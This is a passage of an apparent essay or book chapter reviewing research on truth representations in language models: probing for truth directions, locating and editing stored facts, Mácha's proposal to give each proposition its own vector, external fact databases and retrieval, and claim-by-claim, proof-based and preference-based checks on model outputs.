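Binding shows that a model can represent who lives where, but not that it distinguishes true propositions from false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for this distinction in Llama 2 models, using thousands of simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They recorded the activations mainly at the full stop, where the model had processed the whole statement.

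They then averaged the activations for true statements and for false ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

truth direction = average for true statements − average for false statements

A new statement counts as true if its activation lies far enough along this direction. In the larger models, a direction derived from comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words, so it could not have depended only on features of numbers.

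Mácha objects that language models track what is probable, which is different from what is true. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Across their negated statements about cities, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so the more probable statements tended to be false. Probes they trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at telling which of these statements were true. Llama 2 therefore represents something about truth beyond how plausible the wording is.

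The models also use this information, at least when their task is to judge statements. Marks and Tegmark had the models label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and shifted the activations along a truth direction derived from statements about cities. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the effect was 0.85 when they shifted false statements toward "true" and 0.97 in the opposite direction.

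Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that tests on simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Mácha mentions the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains, which appears in print far more often than its correction. A direction in a model's activations that tracked common belief would classify this myth as true and still classify simple statements about Tokyo correctly.

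### How far the truth directions reach

If a model represented truth in a single way, the same probe should work for any statement in any context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how the preceding text affects probes' outputs. For example, a text says that a picture shows four children playing in water, and then that the children are wet. The first sentence should make the second more credible, and such support generally did affect the outputs. But the outputs often changed too when the first sentence was irrelevant or the researchers had replaced it with random characters.

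In another experiment, Schouten and colleagues shifted the first sentence's activations along the truth direction, and this changed where the second sentence lay on it. The model therefore seems to use this direction in drawing conclusions from a text. The model had no access to the picture, so "true" here means that the text supports the statement.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer of four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly, but it misclassified almost all negated statements. It had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, which is a fact about two concepts. From the middle layers onward, the same kind of probe handled negation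 correctly.

Probes did worse on harder statements. One task from Poulis and colleagues uses sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which is true. They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 50%. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 57% on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 82%. The model's activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but not in the direction that worked for the shorter ones. Scores fell similarly on sums with two or three steps.

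The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before statements about cities, the truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. The question also helped some probes generalize. One trained on two-step sums scored 96% on statements about cities with the question, but transferred only weakly without it. A model may therefore represent truth more uniformly when it has to judge a statement than when it only processes one. If so, a model writing an essay may represent truth less uniformly, because nobody has asked it whether each sentence is correct.

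According to Poulis and colleagues, other recent tests support the same conclusion. In 2025, Yuntai Bao and colleagues found that truth directions transferred well between simple logical variants of a statement, but less well to general question-answering tests. Also in 2025, Patrick Haller and colleagues found that truth probes became unreliable when statements no longer resembled familiar text. In 2026, Zhuofan Ying and colleagues proposed that models encode truth along a spectrum, with some directions that apply widely and others limited to one kind of truth, such as logical or fictional truth. These results are more consistent with a model having several partly overlapping ways of registering truth than with it having one or none.

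### When a probe and the model's answer disagree

Probes sometimes give the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. One possible explanation is that the model represents the truth but outputs something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on GPT-J and GPT2-XL, two models released before ChatGPT. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on questions with two possible answers, using the answer to which it gave the higher probability, a probe trained on its activations, or both combined.

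| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false claims (CREAK) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues sorted the cases where the probe and the model's answer disagreed by how confident each was. If a model represented the right answer but gave a different one, the probe should often be confidently right where the answer was confidently wrong. This pattern was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many mistakes. On the other datasets, it was more common for the answer to be confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, or for each to do better on a different group of questions. On the science questions, combining the two raised accuracy by almost two points over the probe alone, so the answers contained some information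 the probe missed.

The comparison also favours the probes, because they learned from many labelled examples while GPT-J answered without any. GPT-J scored at chance on CREAK, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the result. Their study shows that GPT-J's activations carried better information about how uncertain an answer was than its answers did, but not that the model knew truths it failed to express. That information could still prevent false outputs if the model used it to decide when to decline to answer.

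### Where a model stores facts

In the experiments on binding, the prompt supplied the facts. When a user asks for Kalai's birthday, the prompt contains only a name, and the rest has to come from the model's parameters, or weights. Chalmers uses the traditional distinction between *occurrent* and *dispositional* attitudes. An occurrent attitude is active at a given moment, as when someone judges that France has won more medals than Australia. A dispositional attitude is present even when inactive, as when a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones.

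The best-known attempt to find stored facts is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, which Chalmers describes. They gave GPT-J the input "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer gave this answer, and restored the original activations one place at a time to see which would bring "Paris" back. Apart from the last layer, where the answer emerges, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. When the researchers adjusted that layer so that the model answered "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change affected more than one sentence.

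But the stored item was less flexible than a proposition. The edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can use this belief when asked about either the tower or the city, but the edit worked only when the prompt started from the tower. Chalmers also reports that the method is sensitive to words, so it treats "cheese" and the French "fromage" separately. These limits give some support to Mácha's strict standard, since researchers can change a stored fact but have not found a self-contained unit that the model can use in every way a proposition allows.

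Mácha also describes the middle layers as "constituted during post-training", and he uses this to argue that they are a poor place for propositions, since adjusting one fact can disturb others. The description is mistaken. Pre-training adjusts all of a model's layers, so the middle layers already contain facts before post-training changes them or anyone rewards the model for truthful answers. GPT-J had only been through pre-training when Meng and colleagues located facts in its middle layers, and the two models that Liu and colleagues probed had not gone through post-training either.

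*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how pre-training could teach a model to separate truth from falsehood. It starts from the idea that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. An encyclopedia article that gets its first three facts right, for example, will probably get the fourth right too. A model that registers whether a text has been accurate so far can therefore predict the rest of it better. In the paper's experiments, a single-layer network first memorised individual facts, and only much later developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. Experiments with ordinary pre-trained models supported the same pattern. Mácha is right that prediction does not reward truth as such, but these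 results suggest it can reward a model for tracking whether a text is true.

A model may also represent whether it has any facts about a subject. In a 2025 ICLR paper, Javier Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish people, films and other subjects the model recognises from those it does not. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature made a chat model decline questions about subjects it knew. Strengthening the known-subject feature made it invent details about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers found the features in a model without chat training, which suggests that post-training repurposed an existing signal.

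A feature that signals a familiar name concerns a subject, not a whole proposition. A model may recognise a researcher's name from dozens of his papers and still have no information about his birthday. If the signal is strong enough to make the model answer, the model will have to make up a date. This might have happened with Kalai, although nobody has tested it in his case. A signal tied to the whole proposition, that he was born on a certain day, would be more useful than one tied to his name.

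### Is a missing representation the main cause?

Mácha's own account is more moderate than Pinker's remark. He cites research on truth directions and accepts that current models represent propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors. He objects to this format and proposes giving each basic proposition its own vector. He therefore needs to defend the claim that false outputs arise mainly because models lack separate units for propositions.

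Mácha argues for this by elimination. He says that most hallucinations add claims that the training data never contained, rather than repeating its errors, so the cause must lie in the model's design. This overlooks the simplest reason a model would add a claim, that the right one was missing from the data. Mácha counts incomplete data as part of the truth source problem. Even a model with a perfect unit for every proposition about birthdays would have to guess a date that its training data never contained.

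The design also can't explain why GPT-5-mini gave many more wrong answers when researchers told it to guess. A model still needs a rule for when to assert a proposition, regardless of the format it uses to represent it.

Mácha's thesis better explains errors in which a model has the necessary information but combines or uses it wrongly. CodeLlama omitted a hat from Box 3 because of an instruction about Box 0, even though the text gave the hat's location. The edited GPT-J could produce Rome when given the Eiffel Tower, but not the tower when given Rome. The immediate cause of such mistakes is how the model represents or uses the relation between two things it has correctly identified, though more data about hats or towers might make them rarer.

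## Would grounding whole propositions prevent false outputs?

Storing and grounding whole facts as well as words might prevent errors like CodeLlama's missing hat. In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha proposes a model with a separate vector for each basic proposition, such as "Paris is the capital of France." Developers would ground each proposition by linking it to a checkable state of affairs or to a substitute such as a curated database. Mácha presents this as a research programme and leaves open whether engineers can build such a model.

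### A separate direction for every fact

Mácha takes his model from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which describes the world as made up of atomic facts. An atomic proposition states one such fact. It can have parts, such as names, but it is independent of all other atomic propositions, so nobody can infer one from another.

Mácha wants to carry this independence over to vectors by giving each atomic proposition a direction perpendicular to all the others. Developers could then change one proposition without affecting the rest, just as someone who walks due north on a flat field moves neither east nor west. Current models instead spread each fact over many dimensions, and each dimension helps to store many facts.

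### What editing one fact does to others

To show why independence matters, Mácha cites an experiment in which researchers corrected a model's answer about the capital of Namibia. He reports that the correction made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia.

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) present the same example as a success in the original paper, *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They started with a small model that gave "Namibia" as Namibia's capital, then trained a second network to calculate which parameters to change. Its edit corrected the answer to Windhoek. The model's score for Moscow fell only from −0.55 to −0.56, so Moscow stayed well ahead of the next-best answer, which scored −1.03 after the edit.

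The paper does contain evidence of side effects elsewhere. When De Cao and colleagues corrected an answer by ordinary retraining of every layer, the model kept only about 68% of its other answers, compared with almost 99% when they used their own editor.

Later studies give clearer examples of damage. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) and *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) compare more selective methods with ROME, which Meng and colleagues used to make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In the examples below, researchers inserted a false fact about a country and then tested whether the model still gave the right capital.

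| Inserted fact | Correct capital | Answer after ROME | Answer after the more selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official language of the Soviet Union is Galician | Moscow | Santiago de Compostela | Moscow |
| The head of government of Oman is "Amsterdam" | Muscat | Amsterdam | Muscat |

Recent models are vulnerable too. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. They built a network of 432,562 facts, linking facts that mention the same person, place or thing. After training the models on false replacements for facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, they repeated questions that the models had answered correctly before. Across the four models, about 36% of the answers to questions up to five links from a replaced fact became wrong.

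The damage also spread far from the edited fact. In one test with Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of the answers one link away became wrong, as did 75% of those five links away. Facts whose answers appear in many other facts were the most vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues reduced the average damage in this test from 80% to 68% by also training the model to preserve its original behaviour on a small set of questions about such facts. They used only one training method, with 150 question-and-answer pairs for each false fact, so other ways of updating a model might do less harm.

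There is good evidence that overlapping storage contributes to this. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between facts by comparing the activations they produced in one middle layer of a model. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. The more two facts overlapped, the more an edit to one tended to disturb the other, even across unrelated subjects. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.92 for three older models and five editing methods, though the researchers chose pairs with a wide range of disturbances, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. This result supports Mácha's proposal better than the Namibia example does, because perpendicular vectors would not overlap at all.

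Developers can also reduce interference without giving every proposition its own vector. *Sparse memory finetuning* adds a large table of memory rows to a model and updates only the few rows that the new material uses most. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that this taught a model individual facts with much less forgetting than the usual methods. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised a small model's score on medical exam questions by 2.5 percentage points, while results on two tests of forgetting stayed within about a point of the original model's. The usual methods produced larger gains but more forgetting.

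### Facts that depend on each other

Some facts should change together, so making every fact independent would be a mistake. If Ruth leaves her job at a hospital in Leeds for one in York, a model that learns about her new employer should also update the city where she works. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that edit a model's parameters score below 50% on average in tests of whether such related facts are updated. Existing methods therefore miss facts they should change, in addition to changing some they should leave alone.

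Mácha wants independence only for propositions that are independent in reality, but these are hard to find. Wittgenstein's difficulty came from qualities such as colour. If a spot is red all over, it cannot also be blue all over, so "the spot is red" excludes "the spot is blue". At first, Wittgenstein thought he might not have analysed such propositions far enough. He soon gave up looking for a further analysis and called the idea of atomic propositions a mistake.

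The example of Ruth, Omar and Greta has the same problem. If the twelve sentences about who has which job were independent, they could be true or false in 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Only 64 of these are possible, because each person has exactly one job. A model that stored the twelve sentences separately could mark both "Ruth is a nurse" and "Ruth is a pilot" as true, and nothing in the storage would show the conflict.

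Mácha replies that independence is an ideal for engineers to aim at, and that natural language need not contain perfectly independent propositions. A higher level of the system would handle the logical connections between propositions. This is reasonable, but it means separate storage cannot prevent contradictions by itself. The higher level would have to apply the rule that Ruth has only one job, and it could fail.

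A database can avoid this conflict by storing only one answer to each question. If it has a single field for Ruth's job, entering "pilot" replaces "nurse". But many questions, such as which languages a person speaks, have several correct answers. Zhang and colleagues had to leave such relations out of their network so they could tell clearly whether a model's answer had become wrong.

### How many propositions would a model need?

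Mácha acknowledges that his proposal would require far more vectors than the roughly 50,000 tokens a language model handles. His requirement that the vectors be perpendicular is even more restrictive, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Tulu 2, the model in which Feng and colleagues decoded propositions about people's jobs, has vectors with 5,120 dimensions, so the birthdays of one small town's residents would use up all its perpendicular directions.

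Many more vectors can fit into the same space if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. But each would then overlap slightly with many others, which would bring back some of the interference the proposal is meant to remove.

Separate vectors would also take up a lot of storage. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate that language models can store about two bits of factual information per parameter. Choosing one birthday out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so adding a birthday to what a model stores about a person takes the capacity of just over four parameters. A separate vector with 5,120 numbers would use more than a thousand times as much capacity.

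According to Mácha, no production model worked in the way he proposes as of late 2025. He considers sparse autoencoders and *large concept models* the closest existing techniques. Sparse autoencoders find separate units only after training has spread the facts across the model. Large concept models represent a sentence-sized idea with a single vector, which makes the unit about the right size, but that vector can represent a false sentence as easily as a true one.

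### A fixed stock or free composition

Suppose engineers overcame these difficulties and gave a model a billion true propositions, each with its own vector. They would still have to decide whether the model could say anything outside this set.

If the model could output only propositions from the approved stock, and the stock was accurate and up to date, it would produce no false statements. But it could not produce propositions that depend on information a user has only just supplied, because nobody could have approved them in advance. For example, it could not report that the second clause of her contract conflicts with the fifth, or that the train she described will arrive after her meeting starts.

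If a model can form new propositions, it can also form false ones. A model that represents "Ruth is a nurse" and "Omar is a physicist" and can recombine their parts can produce "Omar is a nurse". Grounding the original propositions does not make the new one true, and neither does grounding the individual words.

A model could be restricted to propositions that follow logically from its stock. From "Ruth is a nurse", for example, it could infer "Ruth is a nurse or a pilot". Valid inferences from true premises never produce false conclusions, so the model could safely produce new sentences this way. This would work well in mathematics, where a few axioms have an enormous number of consequences. But Omar's job does not follow from Ruth's, so the model would still need a reliable way to add new facts to its stock.

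A model that writes freely about new situations therefore needs a way to check what it writes. Storing propositions separately could make claims easier to find, compare and correct, but the check would still have to run on each new claim.

### Models that keep their facts outside

The nearest working systems to Mácha's proposal keep many of their facts in a separate database. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built one with 54.6 million facts. Each entry gives the answer to a question about a person or thing, such as Napoleon's date of birth. The method works in four steps:

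1. Before training, a smaller model marks the facts in the training text and copies them into the database.
2. During training, the main model gets no reward for predicting the marked facts, so it has little reason to memorise them.
3. When the trained model reaches a point where it needs a fact, it produces a special token that starts a search of the database.
4. The software inserts the closest match into the text, and the model continues writing from there.

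In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed this method further. Their database contains 240 million short pieces of text, or 2.2 billion in a larger version. The model searches it with a vector from its internal activations instead of a written query. Developers can correct or delete entries without retraining the model. In a test of forgetting selected facts, deleting the entries worked without reducing the model's general usefulness. Being able to edit facts separately is much of what Mácha wants, although here the facts are outside the model.

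The table shows how a model with 360 million parameters performed with and without the smaller database. The ordinary model is the same size and was trained on the same text. FActScore is roughly the percentage of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model with database | Same model, database switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult short questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
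| Questions that include many little-known subjects (PopQA) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

These are large improvements for such a small model, but most claims in its biographies still lacked support. The database supplies individual details, while the model writes the sentences around them and decides when to search. Feldman and colleagues found that forcing the model to search before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. They also trained a version on more web text and examined its errors on PopQA. Most came from retrieving the wrong entry, fewer from failing to search, and very few from misusing a correct entry. A model can therefore make a false statement by copying a true fact from the database and attaching it to the wrong person.

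### What a citation guarantees

Most commercial systems that advertise grounded answers use *retrieval*, in which software adds relevant passages to the prompt and the model writes an answer from them, often with links to the sources. Richard Dawkins asked Steven Pinker why a chatbot couldn't just look things up on Google, and Pinker replied that hybrid systems now do this.

If the software adds the links itself, the user can be sure that the cited pages exist, but a page may not support the sentence next to its link. Baser and colleagues say retrieval can fail because the model misinterprets a passage or because the passage itself is wrong. The search may also return a passage about someone else with the same name.

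Zhao and colleagues tested retrieval by giving a small GPT-2 model the four most relevant Wikipedia articles. The model then completed 76% of short factual statements correctly, up from 28%, but its FActScore on biographies rose only from 15 to 20. Retrieval helped much more with completing a short statement than with writing a whole text. Small models are easily distracted by irrelevant passages, so we can't infer from these figures how often current chatbots make mistakes when they cite sources.

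Mácha argues that false outputs persist in systems with retrieval because the underlying models still lack proper representations of propositions. The persistence of errors does not establish this, because a model with a perfect vector for every proposition would still produce false outputs if the search engine returned an article about the wrong Michael Jordan.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

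Another approach is to check an answer after the model has written it. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to split a text into short claims and compare each one with a source. Its basic formula is

score = supported claims / all claims

If the source supports 30 of a biography's 40 claims, the biography scores 75%. The other ten may still be true, since the source may not mention them. SAFE, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, also splits answers into claims, but it has a language model search the web for evidence about each one.

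These methods come close to what Mácha wants, because they check whole propositions. They can also guide a model to remove or rewrite claims that fail. However, the checker is usually a language model too, so it can make mistakes when it splits the text or judges the evidence. If an answer contains four false claims and the checker has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, it will catch all four only about 66% of the time.

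Some systems check claims against a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. Zhang and colleagues built their own network of facts by having a language model propose facts and then discarding those they could not verify in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph.

A system can check whether a claim matches an entry in a knowledge graph, but a claim with no matching entry may still be true. Unlike SHRDLU's list of blocks, no knowledge graph is complete, so a system that rejects every claim it can't find will reject many true ones. Graphs also work best with simple relations. The network Zhang and colleagues built has only 39 types of relation, and much of what people write does not fit such a format.

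### True claims in a false story

A text can mislead even if every claim in it passes a check. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Mike, who is violent towards Amy. She later leaves him and goes out with John. A summary that reports the same events but puts the outing with John first falsely suggests that the outing provoked Mike's violence.

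Zheng and colleagues tested whether automatic checkers detect this, using 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a language model split each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a fluent new version in the shuffled order. People who reviewed a sample of 200 agreed in nearly every case that the overall meaning had changed, although the individual events had not.

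The researchers then measured how often a checker rated a correct summary above a misleading one. Guessing would score 50%, and FActScore scored 50.5%. GPT-4o-mini, the language model that FActScore used in this test, scored 64.2% when it judged whole summaries instead of separate claims. Splitting the text had removed information the checker needed. Zheng and colleagues also built a checker that compares both events and their order, and report that it did over 8% better than earlier methods that check a text piece by piece.

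These results extend the recombination argument from grounded words, which can form a false sentence, to true sentences, which can form a false story. In the shuffled summaries, the text implies a false connection without stating it, so a checker that looks only at explicit claims has nothing to reject.

A model can also reach a false conclusion from true claims through a bad inference. Suppose every nurse at a hospital wears a blue badge, and Omar, a physicist who works there, wears one too. A model might correctly state both facts and conclude that Omar is a nurse. A checker that tests each claim separately could catch the error if it had a source for Omar's job. Without one, it would also have to check whether the conclusion follows from the other claims.

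### Checking every step of a proof

Formal proof checking examines the reasoning itself. In a system such as Lean, a person or an AI model writes a statement and its proof in a precise language. A small program checks whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the entire proof if any step fails, even if the proof looks convincing. A model can therefore try many possible proofs, and the program will reject the invalid ones.

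If the checking program works correctly, an accepted proof guarantees that the statement follows from the axioms and definitions. No other method described here offers such a strong guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what the user meant. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. This is correct under Lean's definition, but someone who reads it as ordinary arithmetic will be misled.

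Most everyday claims also cannot be proved. A checker can confirm that if all nurses at the hospital wear blue badges and Ruth is a nurse there, then Ruth wears a blue badge, but it cannot confirm that Ruth is a nurse. That information has to come from another source, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that source.

### When the source is wrong

The truth source problem, the lack of a reliable supply of truths, affects all of these checks. Suppose Ruth has retrained as a pilot, but the hospital's staff list still describes her as a nurse. The false statement "Ruth is a nurse" can then pass every check. A retrieval system can quote the list accurately, a claim-by-claim checker will find that the list supports the statement, and a knowledge graph built from the list will contain the same error. A proof checker will accept any conclusion that follows validly from the list.

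Mácha notes that such errors can also come from search results or from the *system prompt*, which contains instructions from the company running a chatbot and is often hidden from users. He adds that false claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, can attract more attention than their corrections. A system that treated the most frequent claims as true could therefore become more confident in a falsehood as it processed more text.

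Large databases of facts have the same weakness. Feldman and colleagues built theirs by copying text word for word, so that the smaller model that marked the facts could not alter the wording. This makes the database faithful to its sources, but an error on a web page goes into the database unchanged.

Comparing sources helps if they are independent. If two independent sources are each wrong about 5% of facts, both will be wrong about the same fact only 0.25% of the time. If one copied from the other, both will be wrong 5% of the time. Agreement between many websites may be weak evidence if they all repeat the same press release.

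At some point, someone has to stop comparing texts with other texts and look at the staff room, measure the sample or ask Ruth. A robot with reliable detectors could do some of this itself, so Harnad's kind of grounding can help with the truth source problem for things the robot can observe. It would help much less with events that happened long ago or left no trace.

### Does preference tuning ground whole statements?

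Defenders of current models can reply that post-training already works on whole statements. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, judges compare entire responses. Chalmers also argues that training may reward truth, though "imperfectly in a way that leaves room for much unreliability".

This reply partly meets the demand to ground propositions, because the feedback depends on whether the model's statements are true. Training can also improve answers to questions the judges never saw, which a fixed list of approved propositions cannot do.

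But a preference for one response over another does not show which claims in either response are true. Suppose one biography contains nine true claims and one false one, while another contains six true claims and four false ones. Judges who care only about accuracy will prefer the first. Training will then make that whole biography more likely, including its false claim. Developers could avoid this by having judges mark each claim separately, but the judges would still need a reliable source to check the claims against.

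Mácha also objects that tuning can create new errors. He cites research in which models became more likely to hallucinate as the share of unfamiliar facts in their tuning data grew, and other research suggesting that rewards for helpfulness can encourage long, confident answers even when a model is uncertain. These findings are good reasons for care in choosing what to reward, but they do not show that tuning for accuracy must fail. Rewarding admissions of ignorance, for example, reduced wrong answers in the experiments described earlier.

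Even successful tuning only changes how likely a model is to make true statements. It does not check each new statement before the user sees it.
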